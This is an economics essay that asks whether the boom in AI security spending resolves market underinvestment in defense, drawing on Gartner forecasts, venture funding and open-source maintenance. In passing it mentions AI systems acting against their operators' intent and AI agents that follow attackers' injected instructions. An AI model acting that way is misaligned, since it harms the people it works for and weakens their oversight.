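# Does the Boom in AI Security Spending Answer the Worry About Underinvestment in Defense?

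## What the underinvestment worry says, and what counts as AI security spending

Companies and governments buy AI security tools, which either use artificial intelligence (AI) to defend computer systems or protect the buyer's own AI systems. Spending on these tools has grown fast since 2023, as have venture funding for the firms that make them and use by companies. According to an older argument in economics, markets will underinvest in AI-enabled defense because much of the benefit of good defense goes to people who do not pay for it. AI-enabled defense here means any use of AI to prevent, detect or recover from harm, whether or not anyone sells it. Whether the growth in spending answers the worry about underinvestment depends on what the money buys and on how much protection would have been worth buying. Both are easiest to see by considering a single customer.

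### A bank and the library it runs on

A bank might sign a contract for an AI monitoring service that reads its records of logins, transfers and network traffic, flags anything unusual and passes the worst cases to a human. Anyone measuring the AI security market can count the vendor's sale.

The bank's payment system, meanwhile, runs on a library, which is ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs instead of writing it themselves. Suppose this library moves data between computers. It is open-source, meaning that anyone may read, use, change and share its code. A few volunteers maintain it in the evenings. The bank pays them nothing, and market totals don't include their work.

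Sooner or later somebody finds a vulnerability in the library, a flaw that an attacker can use. Many other flaws are just bugs that make a program misbehave without letting anyone in. The fix for a vulnerability is a patch, a change to the software that removes it. A patch protects only those who install it, so a bank that puts off the update stays open to attack even after the patch is available.

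An open-source project's maintainers, who are often unpaid, are responsible for writing the patch, reviewing changes and releasing fixes. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Maintainer Month 2026* (2026), they also sort through reported problems and train newcomers. Maintainers can also quit, and IT Brew's *The challenge of continuity in open-source development* (2026) notes that some succession plans are better than others.

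The curl library, which has many billion installations, is a real example. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that assessing a single report of a suspected flaw takes hours to days. The fix is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed the problem. Most of the work is determining whether the report describes a vulnerability, a bug or neither.

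The bank's library does not appear to be unusual. Companies employ many of the people who write the Linux operating system, but a census of widely used libraries, summarized in the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Usage Trends and Security Challenges Revealed in New Study*, found that only a handful of contributors develop much of the most popular open-source software. Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects* (2026) repeats a claim that 11 of 23 core projects rely on one or two people. That is one Reddit user's count over a short list, so it is more useful as an example than as a measurement. A joint statement on the Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* page says that most maintainers of critical projects get little or no sustained support and carry the responsibility in their own time. The statement is also an appeal for money, but it is consistent with the census.

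Many people outside the field first encountered the problem in October 2026, when a large share of websites went down. The episode involved PHP, an open-source programming language behind nearly 70% of sites. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Quintin (2026) describes PHP as the work of a small number of volunteers in their free time and argues in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that corporations should contribute both money and people. PHP, curl, and the public catalogs of known flaws called vulnerability databases are examples of shared infrastructure, meaning systems that many organizations rely on but no single one pays for in full.

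### Who benefits and who pays

Economists have names for the difference between the monitoring service and the library. A public good is something that nobody can keep others from using and that one person's use does not use up. National defense is the textbook case. A published warning about a computer vulnerability also qualifies, since every organization can act on it and one reader takes nothing from the next. *Understanding Cyber Market Failures* (Healey, Kaplan and McNeill, 2025) makes the point that use does not use up a patch, which helps everyone who installs it without taking anything from others.

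The monitoring service, by contrast, is excludable. The vendor can close the accounts of customers who do not pay, which makes a business possible.

A spillover, which economists call an externality, is a benefit or harm to someone other than the buyer and seller. When one organization adopts email authentication, which lets receiving computers check that a message comes from the address it shows, everyone who gets email sees fewer forgeries. As an example of a harmful spillover, Healey and colleagues cite the Mirai attack of 2016, in which teenage hackers took over hundreds of thousands of webcams and similar devices and used them to disrupt large sections of the internet in North America. Many of the owners had never changed the factory password, and their neglect harmed people who had never bought a webcam. Even good protection may harm others through diversion, in which attackers move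 from a better-protected target to other targets.

An excludable product can have large spillovers. The bank's monitoring service is excludable because the vendor can deny it to anyone who doesn't pay. But if the service catches a gang early and the bank tells other banks how the gang worked, those banks benefit without having paid for the service. So a thriving market in a product doesn't show whether buyers purchase enough of it.

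In *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, Dykstra and Yurcik (2026) base the underinvestment worry on an example much like this one. A financial institution spends heavily on defenses against government-backed hackers and bears the whole cost. Its defenses force the attackers to develop new techniques, which raises the cost of every later attack on the sector, and what the institution learns speeds up detection elsewhere. It cannot charge anyone else for these benefits. A sensible firm therefore stops spending once another dollar would save it less than a dollar, even if that dollar would save other people five. The result is underinvestment, meaning less spending on protection than would be worthwhile if everyone's losses were counted. Dykstra and Yurcik compare this to vaccination, where the person who gets the injection bears the cost and the unvaccinated neighbor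 shares the protection.

The same problem is starker with the library. Suppose a thorough security review would cost more than any one bank stands to lose from a flaw, but far less than all the banks stand to lose together. Each bank, considering only its own losses, correctly declines to pay, so the review does not happen.

Rosenzweig's *Cybersecurity and Public Goods*, an essay from the early 2010s, describes two ways that such a group gets stuck. A free rider doesn't contribute because it expects others to. A member with an assurance problem would contribute, but doubts that enough others will join and so regards the money as wasted. Surveys of the financial industry look consistent with both. In FINOS's *The State of Open Source in Financial Services* (2025), 87% recognized the business value of open source, yet contributions were growing only modestly, in part because of an unclear return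 on investment (48%), which is how a free-riding firm might explain its decision not to contribute. The 2026 edition reports 88% recognition and accelerating contributions, so this reluctance can change.

Rosenzweig also classifies firewalls and intrusion-detection systems, which block or flag unwanted traffic, as private goods, like shoes. A secure network is a club good, which members share and outsiders cannot enter, and information about threats is a public good. These categories are imprecise. One bank's use of a detection program takes almost nothing from another bank, and vendors sell threat information by subscription, which makes it a club good as long as subscribers keep it to themselves. Whether outsiders can be excluded often depends more on a contract or license than on the code.

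Some large banks are now deciding how to share the work of securing open-source software. In June 2026 FINOS, a branch of the Linux Foundation that works with financial firms, said it planned to set up an alliance called OSERA. The Paypers' *FINOS announces plan to launch open source resiliency alliance* gives the reasoning: banks depend on many of the same open-source components, so one flaw puts many firms at risk at once, and it makes little sense for each to pay separately to deal with it. Five banks, among them Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, ran a members-only pilot, according to the Linux Foundation's *FINOS announces intent to form OSERA* (2026). A company called Moderne hardened versions of critical software projects, and FINOS hosted the results. Carter and Ellison (2026), in *AI and Open Source in Financial Services*, say the motive is to save money, since pooling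 the work reduces reliance on expensive and redundant vendor contracts. A repair that only members could install would be a club good, but FINOS's *Guiding Principles* ask signatories to contribute back to the projects they depend on and to treat this kind of security as "shared, not proprietary." The banks have a strong common interest and are few enough to negotiate together, which is about the most favorable setting for such a deal, while the millions of other users of the same libraries have no comparable way to negotiate.

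None of this proves that the market fails. *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure*, a skeptical paper from the Mercatus Center, a pro-market research group, calls it a "colossal error" to infer a failure from a spillover alone. A bank with a lot to lose may buy so much protection for itself that another dollar would do little for anyone else, in which case the spillover is real but needs no correction. Rosenzweig, who sees a role for government in sharing threat information, also takes the evidence from finance as a sign that private firms adequately provide most of their own security. That reading is over a decade old, and it fits the monitoring service much better than the library.

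### Three things that go by the name of AI security

People use "AI security" for at least three activities, and disagreements about whether there is enough of it often arise because people mean different ones.

AI security spending can mean spending on AI that defends ordinary computer systems, as the bank's monitoring service does. It can also mean spending to protect AI models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) from misuse, attack and error. If the bank also runs a customer-service chatbot, someone may give it an input designed to make it reveal account details, or tamper with its training data. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) calls these two categories "AI for cybersecurity" and "cybersecurity for AI," and warns that a hurried rollout of AI defenses may open new vulnerabilities in the defensive tools themselves. The bank therefore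 needs to secure its monitoring service as well as its chatbot.

The remaining activity is defending society against AI-enabled harm, such as a biological attack planned with an AI model's help, the failure of power or water systems, or AI systems that act against their operators' intent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, includes biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks it covers. It also has a chapter on building societal resilience, the capacity to withstand such shocks and recover from them. Some of these are catastrophic risks, where the possible harm exceeds what the responsible organization could lose or pay. Harm beyond the point of bankruptcy doesn't add to a company's own losses, so those losses give it no further reason to be careful.

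The categories overlap. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These safeguards secure an AI model to protect the public. Similarly, a monitoring service at a power company protects both the company and the town it serves.

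Market figures mainly cover the defense of ordinary systems, with a small share for securing AI. They count sales, and the defense of society generates few sales because nobody is billed when an epidemic is prevented. A large AI security market therefore doesn't show whether spending on protection from catastrophe is high or low.

### The level of spending and the shortfall

The underinvestment worry is that people spend less on protection than would be worthwhile if everyone's losses counted. Higher spending narrows that gap only if the worthwhile amount has grown by less, and there is reason to think that amount is growing too. The National Academies expect advances in AI to favor attackers in the near term, because AI reduces the work and skill an attack takes, while much of defense still requires careful coordination between people. As attacks get easier, more protection becomes worth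 buying. Spending could therefore double while the gap either widened or closed, so a rising total by itself neither confirms nor refutes the worry.

Total spending is also hard to interpret when it falls. If AI made monitoring much cheaper, the bank could spend less and be safer.

A spending total also doesn't show where the money goes. The bank may buy more monitoring than it needs while nobody reviews the library. Or banks as a group may be well protected while a small water utility runs twenty-year-old equipment with one part-time technician, and more spending by banks wouldn't pay to fix that. Such a utility is a trailing-edge organization, one that adopts new defenses late because it lacks money, staff or modern systems. Healey and colleagues single out water and wastewater as a sector that may need updated rules, perhaps with federal funding.

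Nobody knows how much security spending would be worthwhile. Harry Coker, then the US national cyber director, complained that there was "not a lot of literature or a good understanding" of the gap between the risks that a business has its own reasons to reduce and those that society needs it to reduce. Healey and colleagues, who quote the remark, agree that the research consists mostly of anecdotes and examples. Dykstra and Yurcik add that researchers cannot say how many data breaches happened last year, because organizations define a breach differently and many breaches go unreported or unnoticed. Without that count, researchers cannot work out how much should be spent on preventing breaches. The missing data weakens both Dykstra and Yurcik's own claim that firms systematically underinvest, which rests on the logic of spillovers rather than a measured shortfall, and any claim that the boom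 proves the shortfall has gone.

Dykstra and Yurcik suggest tracking narrower things that people can observe: how long intruders go unnoticed, how many systems in use still contain known vulnerabilities, and how widely organizations adopt defenses that work. Those measures would reflect the library's missing patch and the utility's old equipment, which sales figures would not.

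## How much is spent on AI security, and what the money buys

Most of the spending figures people cite come from Gartner, a research company that advises both technology sellers and the executives who buy from them. Gartner estimates what customers worldwide pay for security software, services and equipment, and updates its forecast every quarter. Other firms count the money that investors put into security companies. Surveys of which security tools companies use are much scarcer.

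### Total security spending since 2023

In August 2024, Gartner (2024) put worldwide information security spending at $162.1 billion for 2023 and $183.9 billion for 2024. A year later, Gartner (2025) gave $193.4 billion for 2024, $213 billion for 2025 and a forecast of about $240 billion for 2026. Gartner has since raised its 2026 forecast to $247.5 billion, according to *Gartner’s $247.5B security forecast makes post-quantum firewall refreshes the only upgrade*, a Software Strategies Blog post by an analyst who worked from Gartner's detailed data file. An older Gartner (2023) series, called "security and risk management," gave a much higher figure for 2023, $188.1 billion. The table lists each forecast in its own row, in billions of US dollars.

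| Date of Gartner's forecast | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 188.1 | 215.0 | | |
| August 2024 | 162.1 | 183.9 | 211.6 | |
| July 2025 | | 193.4 | 213.0 | 239.8 |
| September 2026 | | 192.9 | 217.7 | 247.5 |

Combining figures from different Gartner forecasts gives the wrong growth rates, because Gartner revises its figures for past years as well as future ones. Between August 2024 and July 2025 it added $9.5 billion to its estimate for 2024, mostly in security software. Comparing the $162.1 billion for 2023 with the revised $193.4 billion for 2024 gives growth of 19%, but the forecast that covers both years has 13.4%. The error is larger with the 2023 series, which has $188.1 billion for 2023. That is more than the $183.9 billion Gartner later gave for 2024, so security spending would seem to have shrunk. About $15 billion of the $26 billion difference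 between the two figures for 2023 is in services, which suggests that Gartner changed what it counted.

A safer method is to take each year's growth from a forecast that covers both that year and the one before, then compound the rates. This gives about 13% in 2024, 13% in 2025 and 14% in 2026, or roughly 45% over the three years. Comparing $162.1 billion directly with $247.5 billion would give 53%. Neither figure is adjusted for inflation.

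Those growth rates are also steady. Gartner's estimate for 2023 was 12.7%, so total security spending was growing almost as fast before most of the AI products came on the market. The share of the money that goes to products with AI in them has changed quickly.

Gartner forecasts that the whole security market will grow 12.7% in 2026, excluding changes in exchange rates, and company growth figures offer a rough check on that. Software Strategies Blog found median revenue growth of 17.3% in the latest quarter among 17 listed security vendors. The *Cybersecurity Mid-Year Market Review* (2026) from Momentum Cyber, an investment bank that specializes in security firms, covers a longer list of 25 companies and gives median expected growth of only 10% for the year. Gartner's forecast falls between the two, so it looks about right, though the check depends heavily on which companies are included.

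### How much of the spending involves AI

In May 2026, Gartner (2026) estimated spending on "AI cybersecurity" at $25.9 billion for 2025 and forecast $51.3 billion for 2026 and $86 billion for 2027. Much of the case for a boom rests on these numbers. According to Software Strategies Blog (2026), $48.5 billion of the 2026 figure, or 94.5%, is for what Gartner calls AI-amplified security. The rest is for securing AI models and agents.

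AI-amplified security is Gartner's name for existing kinds of security product that now have AI built in, such as firewalls, identity checks and laptop protection software. If a bank renews its laptop protection at last year's price after the vendor has added an AI feature, the bank spends nothing extra, but its payment now counts as part of a fast-growing AI market. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner warns that AI-amplified spending is a subset of total security spending, so readers should not add the two together. It makes up 19.6% of the total for 2026.

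Subtracting AI-amplified spending from the total reveals the relabeling. Between 2024 and 2026, AI-amplified spending rises nearly fivefold, from $10 billion to $48.5 billion, while everything else rises from about $183 billion to $199 billion. Gartner forecasts that by 2030 AI-amplified spending will pass $204 billion and everything else will fall to $168 billion. The subtraction is only approximate because Gartner built the two forecasts separately, but it is clear enough that much of the growth in AI-amplified security is money customers were already spending on security. Some of these products are surely better than the ones they replace, though the totals don't show how many.

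Securing AI is a more genuinely new market, but a small one. In August 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast spending of $2.8 billion in 2026 and $4.8 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is about 1.1% of the $247.5 billion total, and the share would still be under 2% in 2027. Buyers spend about $17 on security products that use AI for every dollar they spend on securing AI. Press coverage sometimes conflates the two, but *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027* (Tarre, 2026) notes that Gartner treats securing AI as distinct from the broader AI security market.

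Gartner's breakdown of the $2.8 billion gives some idea of what customers get:

- $508 million for AI application security, which protects programs built on AI models
- $433 million for AI usage control, which governs how employees use AI tools
- $275 million for governance platforms, which help organizations apply their policies and follow regulations
- $251 million for gateways, which manage the traffic between a company's software and the AI models it calls

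The remaining $1.4 billion, almost half, is in a category called "other," so nobody should lean too hard on the details.

Whether $2.8 billion is a lot depends on how much there is to protect. Gartner's May forecast puts worldwide AI spending at $2.6 trillion in 2026, about 900 times as much, but that total is inflated because Gartner counts both a chip and the server that contains it. Spending on securing AI is about 0.6% of the $453 billion forecast for AI software alone. Gartner expects spending on securing AI to grow faster than AI spending as a whole in 2026, by 83% compared with 47%. These comparisons don't show how much protection would be worth buying.

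### Venture funding and acquisitions

Venture funding is money that investors put into young companies in return for part ownership. Two firms, Momentum Cyber and the recruitment firm Pinpoint Search Group, publish usable yearly totals of venture funding for all security companies, in billions of US dollars. Pinpoint's figures appear in three SecurityWeek articles, *Cybersecurity Funding Dropped 40% in 2023*, *Cybersecurity Funding Reached $9.5 Billion in 2024* and *Cybersecurity Firms Secured $14 Billion in Funding in 2025*.

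| Year | Momentum Cyber | Pinpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.6 | over 20 |
| 2022 | 21.2 | 14.5 |
| 2023 | 11.1 | 8.7 |
| 2024 | 13.6 | 9.5 |
| 2025 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| First half of 2026 | 7.5 | |

The two firms' totals differ by several billion dollars a year, presumably because they count different deals, but the pattern is the same. Funding rose by 61% between 2023 and 2025 on Pinpoint's count and by 86% on Momentum Cyber's. Most of this growth was a recovery from an unusually bad 2023. On both counts, companies raised slightly less in 2025 than in 2022, and far less than in 2021.

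The growth did not continue into early 2026 either. Momentum Cyber reports that funding in the first half of the year was 29% lower than in the first half of 2025, with 14% fewer deals. The comparison is a little unfair because June 2025 alone brought in $6.9 billion. AI security companies raised 40% of the money in the first half of 2026, about $3 billion over 79 deals.

That 40% depends on how Momentum Cyber sorts companies. The largest deal it counted as AI security in the half-year was $600 million for Cyera, which sells software that finds a company's sensitive data and keeps it from leaking. Whiting (2026), in *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In September 2026*, describes the product simply as a data security platform. Cyera had also raised $400 million in January. If Momentum Cyber had counted both deals as data security, the AI share would have been about 27%. Vendors now have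 good reason to call themselves AI companies, so some of the apparent shift toward AI security is probably relabeling.

Much of the money goes to a small share of funding rounds. Pinpoint counted 30 rounds of over $100 million across the industry in 2025, which made up 8% of all rounds and nearly half the money raised. Cyera, for example, raised $300 million twice in 2024 and $540 million in 2025. In 2026 it raised $400 million in January, $600 million in June at a valuation of $12 billion, and another $400 million in September from a Goldman Sachs fund.

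Large and small security companies were both still raising money in the fall of 2026. *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In October 2026* (Whiting, 2026) lists Armadin and Upwind among the larger ones with new rounds. Armadin, which uses autonomous AI to probe a customer's defenses the way an attacker would, had already raised $190 million in March. Upwind, which protects cloud systems, had raised $250 million in January. Asymptote Labs, a smaller company, raised $5.5 million to sell a product that protects AI agents while they run.

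The picture is more mixed for the youngest companies. A seed deal is usually a startup's first substantial outside investment. DataTribe, an investment firm, found that AI security accounted for more than one in three US cybersecurity seed deals in the third quarter of 2026. Most of these startups were building ways to secure AI agents. Yet Zorz (2026), in *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*, reports that the number of cybersecurity seed deals fell for a second quarter in a row, while seed deals across all industries reached their highest level in about three years. DataTribe acknowledges that the drop may be ordinary variation, and two quarters is too short a period to establish a trend. Still, AI security's larger share of fewer deals may only reflect investors moving from other kinds of security. We can't tell from the deal counts, because they leave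 out the size of each deal.

Acquisitions produce the largest headline numbers but are the weakest evidence of better protection. Momentum Cyber counted 219 acquisitions in the first half of 2026, of which 29 involved AI security companies, compared with 10 in all of 2025. The consulting company Accenture paid $4.2 billion for three firms, including Dragos, which protects industrial equipment. When one company buys another, the money goes to the previous owners. The purchase itself does not improve customers' protection, although the new owner may later improve the product or sell it more widely. Momentum Cyber's figure of $86 billion "deployed" in cybersecurity since June 2025 combines acquisitions and share offerings with ordinary funding, so it does not measure spending on defense.

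Even ordinary funding is a bet on future sales, and it pays for salespeople as well as engineers. Among listed security companies, Momentum Cyber puts median spending on sales and marketing at 35% of revenue, compared with 22% for research and development. For the fastest-growing group, the figures are 50% and 29%.

### What companies have bought and what they use

A company may buy a license for a security product and not set it up, or run the product with the AI features turned off. Sales figures don't distinguish these customers from those who use the AI features, so only surveys can show how many do.

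The most informative survey is Gartner's own, summarized by Software Strategies Blog. Between March and May 2025, Gartner asked 302 cybersecurity leaders about generative AI, the kind that produces text and code. Fewer than 25% of their organizations were using it for security, while over 60% were piloting it or planning to. The most common use was checking program code for flaws, which 22% had in regular operation. Including organizations still testing it raises the figure to 52%, so it would be defensible to report that half of companies "are adopting" AI for code analysis, even though more than half of those adopters were still testing it. For threat hunting, in which defenders search their own systems for intruders that the alarms missed, 18% were using generative AI and 44% planned to.

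Gartner also warned that many such projects would be superficial and short-lived, because executives were pushing for them without a clear operational need. The warning is worth taking seriously because Gartner's clients include the vendors.

The survey is old for this field, and use has very likely risen since the spring of 2025. It also covers only organizations with at least $250 million in yearly revenue, which leaves out small hospitals, town governments and water utilities, the organizations most likely to lack these tools. Gartner cautions that the results don't represent the market as a whole.

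A much higher figure also circulates, from a Gartner (2026) forecast for Australia. It predicts that over 75% of enterprises will use AI-amplified security products for most purposes by 2028, up from less than 25% in 2025. The 75% figure is a prediction about a broad class of products and does not measure current use. Gartner's estimates are far lower for the most ambitious use, letting AI agents run network security without human oversight. It puts the share of organizations doing this at under 1% in 2026 and expects 10% by 2029.

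### What buyers get, and who else benefits

None of the spending data measures spillovers, but each product's function gives a fair idea of them. Gartner divides the $247.5 billion for 2026 into $126.9 billion for software, $93.5 billion for services and $27 billion for network equipment.

**Cloud security** is the fastest-growing part, with spending of $16.6 billion in 2026 and growth of about 24% a year. These products check a company's rented computers for mistakes, such as a database left open to the public, and monitor the programs that run there. The buyer and the people whose records it holds benefit, but other companies with the same mistake in their own settings do not.

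**Identity** products control who can log in and what they can do once inside. They increasingly cover AI agents as well as people, which is one reason identity was the most active part of the security market in the third quarter of 2026, with 16 funding rounds and seven acquisitions, according to Pinpoint. These products also make business partners whose systems connect to the buyer's safer, because an intruder with a stolen password has one less way in. Little of the benefit reaches anyone beyond those partners and the buyer's customers.

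**Agent security** limits which data an AI agent can reach and which actions it can take. Cyera's chief executive, Yotam Segev, says large companies "need to trust what AI agents can see and do" before they use more of them. This security could substantially benefit outsiders, because an agent that malfunctions or follows an attacker's instructions may do its damage on somebody else's computers. But buyers pay mainly so that they can deploy more agents. If safer agents lead to many more agents, everyone else could end up better or worse off.

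Businesses spend $21.3 billion on **endpoint protection**, which guards individual laptops and servers. This also helps protect others, since attackers often use machines they have taken over to attack more targets, as the Mirai attackers did with webcams.

**Automated monitoring** looks for signs of a break-in and increasingly responds without waiting for a person. Tenex, which raised $250 million in March 2026, sells such monitoring, supervised by human staff. Monitoring also produces knowledge about how attackers work, which helps others only if the buyer or the vendor shares it. A vendor can use what it learns from one customer to protect its other customers, but it has a commercial reason not to help anyone else. Vendors can charge for some of this knowledge, which is why there is a $3.1 billion market for threat intelligence, or information about attackers and their methods.

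**Application security** products test the programs that a company writes or uses. In the first half of 2026, investors put $364 million into firms that make them. How much the public benefits from these products can depend on whether buyers share their fixes. If a bank finds a flaw in an open-source library and sends a fix to the maintainers, every user of the library can benefit, but if the bank fixes only its own copy, the other users stay exposed.

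**Services** are mostly people's time, including that of consultants and outside teams that run a customer's defenses. An hour that an expert spends at one bank is unavailable to anyone else. ISC2, a professional body for security workers, estimated in 2024 that the world needed 4.8 million more of them. In such a shortage, some extra spending raises fees instead of buying more hours of work, and a rich buyer may outbid a poor one for the same expert. AI could ease the shortage by letting each expert serve more customers. Gartner seems to expect this, since it forecasts that AI-amplified services will grow from $364 million in 2024 to $59 billion in 2030.

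Spending in nearly every one of these categories also benefits outsiders, generally as a side effect of protecting the buyer. The benefit is greatest when the buyer chooses to share a fix or a warning. None of the forecast's categories covers maintaining a software library for all its users.

The spending is also concentrated geographically. North America accounts for 52% of the 2026 total and Europe for another 26%. Venture funding is even more concentrated, with US companies receiving 68% in the first half of 2026 and Israeli companies 18%. Because those companies can sell anywhere, where the buyers are is a better guide to who is protected than where the vendors are.

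### Work and results missing from the totals

Gartner's categories cover purchases of software, services and equipment. They exclude the work of open-source volunteers, and grants to their projects unless the money pays for a security product. This year's figures would therefore barely change if every maintainer of a critical library quit.

The wages of a company's own security staff are missing for the same reason. This gap may be growing, because AI makes it easier for companies to build their own tools. In a Gartner survey of 556 organizations in late 2025, 27% relied mainly on internal resources to deploy AI and another 57% combined them with outside vendors. The survey was about AI in general, but security teams can do the same. When a bank's engineers ask a general-purpose model to look for flaws in their code, the bill is probably recorded as spending on AI models, if it is recorded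 separately at all. Market totals could therefore understate how much defensive work companies do. They could also hide a decline, for instance if a company bought an AI product and dismissed the analysts who used to do the job.

Spending can rise after a failure, too. In 2024, Gartner reported that organizations were reassessing their laptop and server protection after a faulty CrowdStrike update caused a widespread outage. Gartner also expected that securing generative AI would take more resources, so part of the later growth pays for protection against risks that companies took on by adopting AI. Other purchases replace equipment that no longer meets requirements, such as firewalls that can't run quantum-resistant encryption. In all of these cases, a company may spend more and end up about as safe as before.

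The largest gap in Gartner's forecasts and the venture counts is that neither measures whether a product stopped any break-ins. A bank that pays $1 million for a monitoring service adds the same amount to the market total whether the service works or nobody switches it on.

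## Three views on whether the boom answers the worry

Sales totals don't measure whether anyone is safer, so people who disagree about the boom argue mostly about who has an incentive to pay for protection and who else benefits when they do. Some think growing demand has largely answered the worry about underinvestment (the demand view). Others think the money is growing in places where there was little to worry about (the underinvestment view). A third group thinks the market makes good tools but does a poor job of getting them to everyone who needs them, and wants governments to help with that (the complement view). Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and some of the writers below agree with parts of two.

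### The demand view

Vaibhav Garg, then a senior director of cybersecurity research and public policy at the cable company Comcast, put the demand view most directly in a conference talk in February 2022. According to SC Media's *These are the 7 market incentive cases for cybersecurity, says Comcast’s Garg*, Garg said the security market had grown from about $3.5 billion in 2004 to a predicted total of over $1 trillion for the five years to 2025, and argued that it would not have grown so much if incentives were mostly misaligned. The two figures cover different lengths of time. A trillion dollars over five years is $200 billion a year, so the market grew about 57-fold, which still supports Garg's point. Comparing the two figures directly would wrongly suggest growth of nearly 300-fold.

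Garg was answering Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped found the economics of security in the early 2000s. Anderson had argued that companies pass the costs of a breach on to third parties, that customers can't judge how secure a product is, and that security gets in the way of products working together, which is mostly what people want from a Bluetooth speaker, for example.

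Garg replied that seven incentives now encourage companies to invest in security. Companies lose more than they used to when someone steals their internal data. Customers write security into their contracts, and they can change vendors more easily, since dropping a cloud service is much less work than replacing a mainframe. A breach damages a brand, and good security can help sell a more expensive product. The other two incentives deal with spillovers directly. When an internet provider supplies its customers' routers, a security problem in one uses up the provider's bandwidth, so the provider has a reason to fix it even if the customer never notices. And a break-in at one online shop makes people wary of all online shops, so the shops have a reason to improve their security together. This last incentive is weaker than it looks, since each shop can free-ride on the others' security.

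In its strongest form, the demand view combines Garg's incentives with some claims about software and AI:

1. As attacks get worse, organizations become willing to pay more for protection.
2. Software costs little to copy, so a vendor that has built a good defense can sell it cheaply to many customers.
3. A vendor uses what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect all the others.
4. The owners of large platforms, such as clouds and web browsers, bear much of the loss when their platforms are unsafe, so they fix flaws for everyone who uses them.
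5. AI makes it affordable to find and repair flaws in old code that nobody could afford to review before.

The conclusion is that growing demand brings protection to most who need it, including many who never pay a security vendor, and that the remaining gap is small. Nobody cited here defends all five premises, so the combined case is stronger than any one person's.

Investors are the most confident that threats raise demand. In Fortune (2025), Chahal, an investor at the venture firm Lightspeed, called security the only market with an active adversary: "As soon as you up your game, they up theirs." The consulting firm BCG similarly concludes from its survey data that AI is adding to demand for security companies, and that customers will pay more for tools that work. Lightspeed invests in startups and BCG advises companies and investors, so both have a stake in the boom. Chahal's remark could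 also mean that each side's improvements cancel out the other's, and everyone spends more to stay about as safe as before.

Recent AI models have tied security spending more closely to threats. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic held back general release. The Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026) describes how the company gave access to twelve partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan, and to over forty other organizations that maintain critical software, through a program called Project Glasswing. Britain's AI Security Institute then tested the model and got better results the more it spent on running it. Willison's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work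 Now* (2026) relays the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion that if the model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone keeps paying, defenders have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them.

If Breunig is right, the amount companies are willing to pay for defense follows attackers' budgets almost automatically. But a company will only try to outspend attackers up to the amount it stands to lose itself. If most of the loss would fall on other people, attackers may outspend the company.

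The demand view's best answer to the problem of the shared library is that security products are cheap to copy. Suppose a thorough review of the library costs $1 million, and each of 1,000 banks stands to lose $50,000 from the library's flaws. No bank would pay for the review alone. But a vendor could do the review once, sell the results to every bank for $5,000 each, and take in $5 million. AI makes this easier by reducing the cost of building the product. An article on the trade news site CyberScoop reports that small teams can now build and improve security products faster than ever before.

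But the vendor has to decide who gets the fixes. If it sends them to the library's maintainers, banks can get them without subscribing, and some will stop paying. Giving them only to customers leaves everyone else who runs the library exposed. The vendor could give the fixes away and charge for something else, such as help with installing them, but then it competes with vendors who can install the same fixes without having paid for the review.

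Vendors face a similar choice about whether to share what they learn from attacks. A vendor with 10,000 customers can see an attacker's new trick at one of them and block it for the other 9,999, but this doesn't help anyone else unless the vendor publishes what it learned.

Platforms do reach people who buy no security products. Healey and colleagues, who mostly write about market failures, accept that Microsoft and Google protect billions of devices and people when they improve their security. Arce (2026), in *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities*, suggests an incentive for them to do so, using a formal model in which an ecosystem's market share rises with its security. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of the loss from poor security the platform owner bears. Healey and colleagues point out that users typically sign away a software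 company's liability in lengthy terms of service. That leaves the loss of customers as the main penalty, and customers of a dominant platform may have nowhere else to go. They also warn that when nearly all computers have the same flaws, attackers can succeed on a very large scale.

The newest part of the demand view is the claim that if a model can find in hours flaws that careful people missed for decades, a lot of old code that was too expensive to review becomes worth reviewing. Kertai and Castro, in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, give the example of a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos found in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers specialize in security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

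A reader's email in *Another possible cyberequilibrium?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, takes this argument further. The reader accepts that AI makes exploits (working methods of attack) much easier to find, but argues that each one is worth less because defenders will patch sooner. Suppose a government stores exploits for use in a conflict, and an opportunity to use them arises at random about once a year. An exploit that keeps working for 300 days has about a 56% chance of still working when the opportunity arises. If defenders close the flaw within 10 days, the chance falls below 3%. At those odds, looking for flaws in most systems may not be worth the money, and the reader finds this equilibrium plausible.

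This works much better for stockpiles than for ordinary crime, because a ransomware gang can attack on almost any day and doesn't need to wait for a useful moment. The 10 days also have to run until users install the patch, which may be long after the maintainers release it.

Garg and Dev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, argue more generally that AI narrows the gap between attackers and defenders. They reason that a side which is already ahead has less to gain from AI. A company that has to stop every employee from clicking on every malicious email starts far behind, because the attacker needs only one mistake, so AI should help the company more than the attacker. In a "zero trust" design, the network verifies everyone before giving access, and an intruder must get past several barriers in a row. The defender then starts ahead, so the attacker should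 gain more from AI, and the best-defended organizations could lose some of their advantage.

Garg and Dev call this a hypothesis and leave formal models and experiments to later work. They also expect AI to bring more people into cybercrime, and they don't argue that markets alone will provide enough defense. So their paper supports the demand view less strongly than its subject might suggest.

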